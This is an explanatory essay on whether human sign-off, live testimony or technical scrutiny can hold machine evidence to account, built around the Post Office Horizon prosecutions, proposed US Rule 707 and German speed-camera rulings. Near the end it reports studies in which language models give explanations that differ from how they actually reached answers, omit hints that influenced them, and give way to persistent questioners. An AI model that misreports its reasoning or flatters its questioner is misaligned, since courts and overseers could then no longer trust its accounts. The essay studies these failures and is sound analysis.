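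Sign-off rules can create the same situation on purpose. Charlotte Tschider, whom Coleman cites, warns that at its worst a human in the loop protects the creator of a harmful system from liability and prevents any real examination of the technology. If the fraud program wrongly accuses 1,980 people, the agency can point to a reviewer who approved 1,881 of those accusations. The company that made the program can do the same, since its contract may give the final decision to a human. The reviewer may not have had the payslips or the time to find out that the claimants were honest.

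The objection has less force against the laws on police reports. An officer who attended an incident can check the draft against her memory and the recording, and correct it. If she verifies a false confession without reading it, she deserves blame. So does the caseworker who released the benefits letter knowing that it was wrong. Elish's idea applies to people who lack knowledge or control, and how much of either a signer has depends on the task. An Indian branch manager who certifies that her computer was working "to the best of her knowledge" resembles the operators at Three Mile Island much more than a Californian police officer does.

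In *Strange Loops* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser count a human as being in the loop when a machine does the initial sorting and a person has some meaningful influence over individual cases, up to overruling the machine. They ask both whether a system involves a person and whether it appears to outsiders to do so. A system can appear to involve a person when it doesn't, or appear fully automated when a person is involved.

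The Baltimore citations with a dead officer's signature appeared to involve human judgment but did not. In *Weeden*, by contrast, two lower courts treated ShotSpotter's report as the work of a computer, although the company normally had reviewers listen to the recordings. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argue that such mismatches make it harder for individuals to decide how to respond to a system, and for the public to govern it. A claimant may give up and pay because she believes an official has studied her case, and a defendant who doesn't know that a person reviewed the evidence may never ask for that person to testify.

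A signature can therefore be worse for the accused than no signature. If the claimant were told that a program had generated the letter and that nobody had checked her payslips, she would at least know what to challenge. Jurors may likewise give more weight to a match that an analyst has approved if they don't know that she approves nearly all of them.

### What could make a signature carry judgment

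Defenders of sign-off can accept most of this evidence and reply that it counts only against bad reviews. They would give the reviewer enough time, information other than the machine's answer, and authority to overrule it without harm to her career. The Allegheny staff had some of these advantages and caught some errors. Coleman's reviewing analyst would have all three.

Time is the easiest to measure. At two minutes each, reviewing the 2,880 flags would take 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. At half an hour each, it would take 1,440 hours, or about four-fifths of a working year. An agency that expects its reviewer to finish in two weeks has in effect decided that she will approve nearly everything. Neither California nor Utah sets a minimum review time, and a minimum might only encourage officers to leave documents open on the screen without reading them.

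A reviewer needs information more than time, because if she sees only the flag, she has nothing to test it against. She would need the claimant's payslips, and ideally she would form her own view of the case before seeing the program's conclusion. But reviewing the evidence first removes much of the saving that led the agency to automate. Andrew Keane Woods, whom Coleman also cites, points to evidence from several settings that keeping a human in the loop cancels the advantages of automation and sometimes makes results worse. In the fraud example, half an hour of work per flag seems worthwhile because it would spare 1,782 honest people an accusation. It would be harder to justify if only 30 of the 2,880 flags were wrong.

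Colorado and the EU both require that the reviewer have authority, but this is harder to guarantee by law. She may have it on paper and still know that her manager will ask about every flag she rejects and none that she approves. The interviews in the European experiment suggest that people in this position look after the organisation's interests. An agency could correct this by asking her to give reasons for approvals as well as rejections.

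The remaining reply is that reviewers will work more carefully if they know that somebody may question them. If this is right, a testimony requirement would improve sign-off even in cases that never reach court, and the two rules would be more effective together than separately. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from relying on a computer aid.

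The result did not fully hold for professionals. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable.

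Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain their decision to a well-informed audience that is interested in how they reached it as well as in the result. It should also be hard for them to guess what that audience wants to hear. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision tend to defend it.

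Cross-examination meets some of these conditions. A reviewer who may have to testify knows this before she signs, and a good defence lawyer will ask how she checked. But she usually answers to an employer whose wishes she can guess. By the time of the trial she has committed herself to the match, so the questions may lead her to defend it. Annie Dookhan testified regularly while she was faking drug tests, so frequent questioning does not deter everyone.

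Most reviewers are also unlikely to be questioned about any one report. At Michigan's rate of about 1 per cent, a reviewer who signed 2,880 reports would testify about 29, nearly all in cases where the defendant had refused to plead guilty. An agency could instead pick 29 approvals at random and have an independent examiner question her about each, with the file in front of them. She would not know in advance which approvals would be picked, and people who had paid or pleaded guilty would be as likely to benefit as those who had insisted on a hearing. Researchers could also give a mixture of correct and incorrect output to reviewers who expect such questioning and to reviewers who do not, and compare the results. This would test the claim about deterrence more directly than experiments with pilots can.

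## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Between 2000 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on figures from its accounting software, Horizon. Engineers at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, signed statements vouching for it, and one defended it before a jury. The prosecutions tested, on a larger scale than any experiment has, whether a human witness makes an accusation based on computer output accountable.

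### From a shortfall to a criminal charge

Post office branches began using Horizon in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches under contract. Horizon recorded each stamp sold and each pension paid out, and at the end of an accounting period it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster counted what was there and entered the total. If it was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

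A shortfall might mean theft, a miscounted bundle of notes, or a mistake in the software. The Post Office usually treated it as a debt that the subpostmaster had to pay. A subpostmaster who could not pay, and who needed to open the next morning, could make the accounts balance by declaring cash that was not there, which was false accounting. When auditors counted the cash, the Post Office had a missing sum and a false declaration, and it brought its own prosecutions.

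Horizon's output became an algorithmic accusation only when investigators assumed that the missing money had existed and that the subpostmaster had taken it. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge. When subpostmasters pleaded guilty, as she did, no jury heard evidence about the software.

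Counts of the people affected vary. The Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash the convictions in bulk, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* puts the number of convictions at around 900, including cases brought by other prosecutors. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, estimated in the first volume of his final report, in July 2025, that courts had convicted about 1,000 people and that another 50 to 60 had been prosecuted but not convicted. Any defendant whose lawyer won by asking the right questions would be among those 50 to 60, so the convictions alone cannot show how often questioning worked.

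### Section 69 and the presumption of reliability

When Horizon was being designed, English prosecutors who relied on a statement in a computer-produced document still had to meet the requirements of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document. A person responsible for running the computer could certify both points in writing, to the best of their knowledge and belief.

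The requirement was easier to meet than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills, and held that she did not need to be a computer expert.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, asked for views on changing the rule. According to GRIP, the Post Office replied that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. The Commission concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended relying instead on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

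*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing by a group of experts on Bentham's Gaze, a University College London blog, quotes the Commission asking how the defence could produce evidence of a malfunction without knowing how the machine worked. The Commission answered that very little evidence might be enough if the defendant could not be expected to produce more. Once the defence had raised the issue, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. The Commission believed that this would work fairly.

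According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented subpostmasters, argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed. A subpostmaster could enter every sale correctly, see no warning, and still have a shortfall.

It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The Bentham's Gaze briefing says that the Post Office relied on it. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, which has followed the affair closely, says that to its writer's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Both may be right, because a presumption lets a prosecutor leave something unproved without citing it.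 When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove that there had been none.

Keeping section 69 might not have prevented this, because the certificates would have been signed by people who had not tested the claims in them. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu staff went on signing statements in nearly the same words as the section, saying that the system had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the data. In the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, one of them denied that the company had standard wording for such statements, and the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the witness had tried to mislead the court.

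Section 69 was also in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls recorded by Capture, an earlier program. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that Capture depended on corrupted floppy disks and was wrong. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal. In May 2026 the Post Office confirmed it would contest the appeals. If they succeed because the program was faulty, they will show that people could be wrongly convicted on software evidence under the older, stricter rule.

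### The engineer in the witness box

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. She had already admitted false accounting when she stood trial for theft at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Unlike most of the accused, she had a computer expert, Charles McLachlan, who suggested several ways in which Horizon might have produced the shortfall. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, to answer him.

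Jenkins was a much better informed witness than the technicians and laboratory heads in earlier sections. He understood Horizon's design, could search Fujitsu's records, and answered questions from a lawyer assisted by an expert. He discussed a known bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, and explained why he thought it had not affected Misra's accounts. The prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was robust and that Misra would have noticed a computer problem. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison.

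The jury did not hear about a second bug, which had affected about 60 branches. It made a discrepancy disappear from a branch's accounts but not from the Post Office's. The branch received no warning and would have believed that its books balanced. Notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office recorded a worry that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. Jenkins had written a note about the bug less than a month before Misra's trial, and it reached a Post Office lawyer days before the trial.

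The prosecution's case depended on the claim that a user would notice if something went wrong, and the note described a fault that users could not notice. McLachlan could have used the note to challenge that claim even if the fault had never affected Misra's branch. There was an argument for leaving the note out, because the fault was in a new version of Horizon that branches began using in 2010, and Misra's shortfalls dated from between 2005 and 2008.

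A lawyer could have asked Jenkins whether he knew of any faults that subpostmasters could not see. Jenkins would then have had to mention the note, explain why he thought it irrelevant, or give a false answer. But without the records, the defence had no particular reason to ask and could not have checked his answer. McLachlan could offer only possible explanations, while Jenkins had the company's data.

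After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that Jenkins's expertise had helped them destroy every suggestion the defence had made. The live witness had therefore made Horizon harder to challenge. The lawyer also hoped that the result would discourage others, who had never had a chance to question Jenkins, from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, reviewed statements Jenkins had supplied in other cases. He advised that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them, breaching an expert witness's duty to the court, and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again. Misra's lawyers did not see this advice until the appeals in 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not set out to mislead anyone and had not understood what the law required of an expert.

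On that account, Jenkins failed partly because the court treated him as an independent expert when he was an employee explaining his company's product. Coleman's principles for choosing a proximate witness would not have excluded him, because he had the involvement and knowledge that Coleman looks for and could speak for a system that many people had built. The principles don't cover whether the witness's employer would suffer if the machine turned out to be wrong, or whether the defence has seen the records behind the witness's answers.

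An honest witness could face a similar difficulty. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, fought a civil case against the Post Office without a lawyer because he could not afford one. Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support engineer, testified that she had found no sign of a fault in the system. In 2007 the judge concluded that the shortfall at his branch was real, and Castleton had to pay about £26,000 plus legal costs of more than £300,000. Chambers later complained to colleagues that Fujitsu had blundered by not disclosing all the relevant records. She had known that some event logs existed, but not whether anyone had given them to Castleton's side.

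### What finally exposed the software

*Bates* took a different course because 555 claimants pooled their cases and found outside investors to pay for them. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the claims, according to Lord Beamish in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The claimants eventually obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its fault records, which their expert worked through.

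Witness testimony also mattered. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that support staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence on the point. The Post Office did not call Jenkins, although some of its evidence came from him, so the claimants could not question the person who knew most. In December 2019 Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

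Roll had no stake in defending Horizon, and by the time the Fujitsu witnesses took questions, the claimants' lawyers had documents to contradict them with. Misra's lawyer had neither such a witness nor such documents. The comparison is strong evidence that a knowledgeable witness is not enough for accountability, but weaker evidence on whether one is necessary. The fault records alone would probably have shown that Horizon was unreliable, but Roll helped to show how much Fujitsu could do inside a branch's accounts.

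The Ministry of Justice drew a narrower conclusion in its announcement *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. It attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and warned that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. GRIP reports that the Post Office had a policy of withholding evidence of possible system failures from the people it prosecuted. English law already required prosecutors to disclose material that might help the defence, but a defendant can enforce that duty only by asking for documents, and may not know which ones exist. The presumption made this worse, because a prosecutor who does not have to prove that the software works has no need to collect its fault records.

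### Proposals for reform

Marshall and other experts proposed a two-stage disclosure procedure in 2020, at the request of the MP Alex Chalk. The government replied that it had no plans to review the presumption. After public anger over Horizon, the Ministry of Justice held a 12-week call for evidence that ended in April 2025. One response was Lawal, Paul and colleagues' *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), from a research project on AI in criminal justice. In early 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, and others tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill, first with Amendment 61, which would have restored section 69, and then with the narrower Amendment 21.

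| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What the prosecution must do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | Use of any computer-produced document | Show that the computer was working properly, by certificate or witness |
| Presumption of reliability, since 2000 | Evidence that the computer was faulty | Prove that it was reliable |
| Two-stage disclosure | A reasonable challenge, if reliability matters to the outcome | Hand over bug records, audits and evidence of how changes were controlled, then more if these reveal problems |
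| PROBabLE Futures | Use of software-generated evidence, with more scrutiny for more complex and opaque systems | Prove that the output is reliable, and disclose errors, updates and logs |
| Amendment 21 | A challenge that the court considers reasonable | Satisfy the court that the evidence is reliable |
| Government's proposed court rules | Computer-generated evidence that could decide an issue | Give enhanced disclosure and meet safeguards yet to be written |

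The two-stage procedure most directly addresses what went wrong in Misra's case. The first item on its list is a record of known bugs, their effects and what the company did about them, so Jenkins's note should have been among the documents. According to the proposal, the burden is light because any well-managed system already has such records. A prosecutor could still hide them, as the Post Office did, but a standard list would help a judge notice a gap, as Judge Catena did in the Hillary case. The proposal also requires evidence that somebody with suitable authority and knowledge carried out the search properly. The court could then question a responsible human about the disclosure, which in Horizon's case was a more useful subject than the software's general quality.

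Lawal and colleagues would go further and make the prosecution prove reliability from the start. Their definition of software-generated evidence excludes mere recordings of human action, such as text messages, but includes a shortfall calculated by Horizon. They propose three tiers: complex probabilistic systems such as AI, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Horizon is hard to place in these tiers because it contained no AI and did ordinary arithmetic, so a hurried court might class it with the simple devices. The scheme would work only if judges remembered that the tiers also depend on transparency and outside regulation, since subpostmasters could not see Horizon's records and no regulator had approved it.

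The main objection to all the stronger proposals is that they might cover too much evidence. In a committee debate in February 2026, the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle for defendants" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). But she feared that restoring section 69 would bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would apply to text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency as well as to complicated accounting software.

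She gave fuller reasons in March (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). She said that an estimated 90 per cent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence for the prosecution. In a rape case, this might be messages between the defendant and the complainant on a platform whose owner is abroad, and the police could not compel the company to certify that its computers were working. She added, from her experience as a defence lawyer, that the defence would challenge whatever it could. Respondents to the call for evidence had not agreed on a definition of computer evidence, or even on whether there was a problem.

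Amendment 21 partly addressed Levitt's concern. It would have admitted evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge, so a judge could have dismissed a tactical objection to an ordinary text message. Levitt replied that it would still cover routine material, such as a single downloaded message, and that a mistake in an Act is hard to correct. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for Hamilton, said that France, Germany and India were much more restrictive and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt (Parallel Parliament). India is a doubtful model, because the people who sign its certificates may not know about a design fault.

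Levitt said the Lord Chancellor would instead invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Prosecutors and judges must follow these rules, and the committee can revise them quickly as technology changes. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that basis.

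Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had signed it, asked how defendants without access to the system could make their case. Levitt answered that once a defendant raised a real issue, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. The Law Commission gave a similar assurance in 1997. Misra did raise an issue, with an expert's support, and the prosecution responded by calling Jenkins. Whether the new rules would have helped her depends on whether they would have required the prosecution to produce his note before he testified.

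The bill became law in spring 2026 without changing the presumption. On 29 June the committee made the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, most of which took effect on 5 October. They cover matters such as arrest warrants and the suspension of internet addresses, but not the reliability of computer evidence.

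## Testing the machine without a human witness

The jury convicted Seema Misra even though her lawyer could question a Horizon engineer, whereas the *Bates* claimants won after obtaining Fujitsu's fault records. The comparison supports a rival view of accountability, that the accused needs a real chance to challenge the machine's output. Questioning a live witness is one way to do that, but it works poorly for some machines.

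### Confrontation as scrutiny

Roth (2022), in *What Machines Can Teach Us about "Confrontation"*, argues that the Confrontation Clause already guarantees "a meaningful opportunity to scrutinize the government's proof, whatever its form". On her reading, certain human witnesses must still come to court, but a defendant could also obtain important background information about the evidence before trial, whether or not that information suggested he was innocent, and could challenge the evidence in front of the jury. A driver accused on the basis of results from a fully automated blood laboratory might have nobody to question under current law, but on Roth's reading could demand the laboratory's maintenance logs and error rates.

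Roth thinks that American courts came to equate confrontation with cross-examination for historical rather than principled reasons. Lawyers became more important in trials after the Constitution was written, an influential treatise by John Henry Wigmore praised cross-examination, and later judges followed earlier ones.

During the pandemic in 2020, courts postponed jury trials instead of holding them by video, largely because nearly everyone assumed that a defendant had to face the witnesses in the same room. Roth (2023), in *The Fallacy of "Live" Confrontation*, agrees that physical presence matters but objects to judging everything else by it. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to read the Confrontation Clause as giving defendants a general right to see a witness's earlier statements, so the Clause does not guarantee that a defendant who faces his accuser will learn that she told the police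 a different story. The Court has also refused to let defendants use the Clause to prove that an absent accuser made false allegations before.

Roth also searched a database of American cases and found the phrase "live testimony" once before 1950 and more than 10,000 times altogether. She compares it to "live music", which musicians' unions promoted as a phrase in the 1950s, when recordings threatened their members' jobs. The count is better evidence about the phrase than about the practice, because nobody needed to call testimony live before recordings and video existed. Raleigh was already demanding to meet Cobham face to face in 1603.

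A bigger difficulty for Roth is that the Clause refers to "witnesses", and *Crawford* treats cross-examination as the test that the Constitution prescribes. But a right to scrutinise machine evidence does not have to come from the Confrontation Clause. In *Yalçınkaya*, which concerned ByLock data, the European Court of Human Rights based a similar right on the general right to a fair hearing.

Coleman replies that access to a machine's code helps with reliability but not with dignity, so he would give defendants a human witness as well. Roth and others have suggested that openness also serves dignity, because an accusation is more demeaning if nobody can explain it to the accused. But a defendant who cannot pay an expert will learn very little from source code.

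### Matching the test to the machine

In *Moon*, a federal appeals court asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph. Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, answers that the defence could send written questions to the people who run the machine and learn more from its error rates. Welton assumes that a right to confront machines should exist and asks which form would be useful for each machine.

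He sorts machines by six features:

- how many inputs they use
- whether anyone can reproduce those inputs
- whether people wrote the rules or the machine learned them from examples
- how complex the code is
- how much discretion the operator has
- whether the equipment or software deteriorates

He then considers live testimony from operators or programmers, disclosure of source code, wider discovery (the exchange of information before trial) and a chance to run the software, which he calls "tinkering".

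| What the defence gets | Where it helps most | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony from the operator | A police officer adjusted a photograph before searching for a face, or a lie-detector session that nobody can repeat | A technician followed a fixed routine |
| Testimony from a programmer | The code is too tangled for an outsider to read cheaply, or the programmer chose the cut-off scores | The program learned its rules from data |
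| Source code | People wrote the rules, as in a breath tester | Face recognition and other systems that learn from examples |
| Error rates, training data, logs and earlier outputs | Systems that learn from examples, standard routines, sensors that wear out | Nobody knows the right answers against which to measure errors |
| A chance to run the software | Crash simulations and other systems with many inputs | The original input no longer exists |

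The difference between code and data matters most for newer systems. If a face recognition program often misidentifies Black people because its makers trained it mostly on white faces, an expert could read every line of code without finding the cause. The expert would learn much more from the training photographs and separate error rates for each group. In Weeden's case, Welton thinks ShotSpotter's error rates would have been more useful than its code, because the system uses machine learning to recognise gunfire.

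Earlier outputs can be just as important. In *People v. Knight*, a New York case, prosecutors disclosed the top 13 possible matches from a face recognition search and withheld the other 230. The full list would have shown the defence how many other people the program had returned as possible matches for the suspect.

Welton also thinks judges exaggerate how hard it is to find the right programmer. Software companies normally record who wrote each line and when, although the last person to touch a line may only have added a space. His scheme keeps a human witness where a person made choices that no record captures, and otherwise relies on documents and tests. A drawback is that the defence needs to know what kind of machine it faces before it can choose, and the company that made the machine may be the only one able to say.

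### Running the program again

In an invented example, a benefits agency's fraud program scores each claim from 0 to 100 and flags any that score 80 or more. One claimant's claim scores 84. Her expert obtains a copy of the program and reruns it, changing one fact at a time to see how the score changes.

| Input | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Her claim as filed | 84 | Yes |
| The form arrived on time instead of a week late | 82 | Yes |
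| A different postcode | 83 | Yes |
| No recent change of bank account | 58 | No |

She now knows that she would not have been flagged if she had kept her old bank account, so she can explain that her branch closed. The operator who loaded the file could not have told her that the account mattered, and the developer might not have known either if the program had learned its rules from past cases.

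The rerun cannot show whether people who change banks are more likely to commit fraud. For that, someone has to validate the program by running it on cases whose answers are known. The number of cases needed depends on the error rate the maker wants to claim. If a DNA program makes no false matches in 300 tests, the tests still do not rule out an error rate of around 1 per cent, because a program with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in a million would take about three million tests without a mistake.

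Some lawyers would accept good test results in place of an explanation of how a program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules, gave its members extracts from an article by Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney that argues for this. They borrow an example from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights. Most people would choose the second, but by the arithmetic above, 100 safe flights do not rule out a 3 per cent risk of a crash on the next one.

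The test cases also have to resemble the real one. The Justice Department told the committee that a general validation, by a university for example, is "meaningless" because each laboratory has its own instruments, staff and conditions. In the Hillary case, the judge excluded a STRmix result because the laboratory had never tested the program, which supports part of this view. But outsiders could still check how the laboratory ran its own tests, or send it samples with known answers.

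The agency can also check its results with a second program. Suppose it runs its 2,880 flagged claims through a different program that also catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest claims. If the two programs make unrelated mistakes, both will flag 810 fraudulent claims and about 40 honest ones, so 95 per cent of the claims flagged by both will be fraudulent, compared with 31 per cent of those flagged by the first. As with two reviewers, the gain disappears if both make the same mistakes.

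Changing one input at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. The fraud program might count a new bank account against someone only if they have also moved house. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, too many to try by hand.

Samuel Judson and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Put the Car on the Stand* (2023). They translate a program's decision-making into a logical formula so that an investigator can ask, for example, whether a self-driving car would still have pulled out if the other driver's indicator had been off. A solver, a program that analyses such formulas, either finds circumstances in which the car would have pulled out or proves that there are none within the limits the investigator set. The investigator can use the answer to choose the next question, as a lawyer does with a witness.

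The researchers demonstrated the method on an invented car crash. The method requires access to the program itself and a correct description of the scene from the investigator, and its formulas can become too large to solve as the software grows. But where it works, it gives an answer about every case the investigator has specified, which a rerun or an engineer's recollection cannot do.

### Questioning a language model

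Unlike a gas chromatograph, a language model can answer questions, and a New York court questioned one in *Matter of Weber*, a dispute about a trust. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages, but he could not remember what he had typed or say how Copilot reached its answers. In its October 2024 decision, the court reported that it had entered the same calculation question into Copilot repeatedly and received a different figure each time. When the court asked whether the calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them.

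The changing figures were good evidence that Copilot's arithmetic was unreliable in that case. Its cautious advice was much weaker evidence, because Copilot might well have given the same advice about a correct calculation.

Questioning the model would count as cross-examination only if its answers revealed how it had reached its conclusion, and they may not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps one of the company's models used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

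Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), hid hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a model drafting a DNA report might be influenced by a detective's note that the suspect has a criminal record and never mention the note.

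Unless the laboratory saved the original session, the lawyer would also be questioning a model that is reading last year's report for the first time, and its explanation would be newly written. Language models also tend to go along with the person they are talking to, so a persistent defence lawyer might get the model to withdraw a correct match, and the prosecutor might then get the model to reinstate it.

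People misreport their reasons too, but an eyewitness remembers the event, however badly, and a lawyer can compare her answers with the street lighting and with what she told the police. An oath would not make a model's answers more reliable because, unlike an eyewitness, a model cannot be punished for lying.

It makes more sense to treat the model's answers as further output to test. The defence could run the same laboratory data through the model a hundred times, count the matches, then remove the detective's note and repeat the test. If the matches fell from 95 to 40, the jury would learn that the note had affected the conclusion, whatever explanation the model produced. The laboratory would need to have kept the exact instructions, the version of the model and its settings, which the expert in *Weber* had not done.

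The Justice Department argues that machine-learning output can never be perfectly replicated because the machine is always learning. Some systems do learn continuously, but many stay the same until their makers update them. If the software's answers vary by chance, running it many times will show how much.

### Getting access

German courts generally accept a speed camera reading without hearing an expert if the device was approved and the police used it correctly, unless there is a concrete sign of error. A driver who has only a photograph and a number can seldom point to one. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for a driver whom the lower courts had fined and banned from driving for a month. The authorities had refused to give him measurement data that were not in his case file.

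The court left the simplified procedure in place, but held that the right to a fair trial entitles a driver to request relevant information that the authorities hold outside the file, including raw data. He must ask in good time and specify what he wants, but he does not first have to show that the reading was wrong. The English presumption of reliability puts defendants in a similar position. The German decision lets the driver look for evidence of a fault without an engineer being called to testify.

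The right covers only data that exist. In 2019 the constitutional court of Saarland, a German state, had gone further, holding that courts could not rely on a reading from a device that did not store the raw data needed to check it. This rule excludes an output that the defence cannot test, even if a person can defend it. In 2023 the federal court turned away complaints seeking a similar result, finding that the drivers had not argued them adequately.

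Access to a program may be of little use to someone who cannot afford to have it examined. Welton reports that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code and that one defendant needed $15,000 for a review. He advises public defenders against routinely requesting source code, and thinks that running the software will usually be cheaper. Because a fault in the software affects every defendant it is used against, a public body or a defence organisation could test a program once and share the results. It would still have to check separately for problems specific to one case, such as a contaminated sample.

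The Justice Department warned the committee that a crime laboratory could win many challenges to an instrument and then lose one, after which defendants everywhere would cite the loss. That would help defendants who cannot afford an expert. Most subpostmasters could never have paid for the litigation that exposed Horizon's faults.

Companies object that disclosing their source code would reveal trade secrets, and American judges have mostly refused requests for the code on that ground or because they considered it irrelevant. Welton replies that companies already hand over code in civil lawsuits, under court orders that restrict who may see it. A New Jersey appeals court granted a defendant access to TrueAllele's code in 2021. Legislatures could also avoid the problem by paying for forensic software whose code is public.

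Testing could also help the many defendants who never go to trial, provided the prosecution discloses the error rates before offering a plea deal.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rulemakers have been considering whether a judge's review of a machine's reliability could replace an expert's testimony. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. It requires the party calling an expert to satisfy the judge that four things are more likely than not to be true. Applied to an expert who testifies that a face recognition program matched the defendant to a picture taken at night, they are:

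1. The testimony will help the jury, for instance because the picture is too poor for jurors to compare the faces themselves.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data, so the picture must contain enough detail.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods, which tests of the program on known faces could show.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to this case, so the tests must have included pictures taken at night.

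Rule 702 is written for witnesses. It is not clear that it applies when a police officer who only pressed the button reports the match, or when the prosecution relies on a certificate under Rule 902(13). Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee wanted to close this gap.

The draft of Rule 707 that the committee published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness, the machine's output would have to pass that rule's four-part test. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a mercury thermometer.

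The committee held two hearings in January 2026, and the comment period closed on 16 February. The committee had received 59 written comments by then and eventually received more than 70. Of the 59, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department was among the opponents of Rule 707. In a letter of 13 February, it argued that the rule was largely a solution "in search of a problem" and would apply to almost nothing, because Rule 702 already covers machine output that needs an expert to introduce it, and Rule 707 would not cover output that doesn't. The department also feared disputes over routine evidence. It noted that the drafters had named two kinds of thermometer as simple instruments, and asked about the sensors in ovens and refrigerators.

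Its list of outputs that should remain outside the rule included accounting software, because companies rely on such programs without checking every result. The Post Office relied on Horizon, its accounting software, in the same way. An exemption for business records that people commonly trust would have covered Horizon, the machine that did the most damage.

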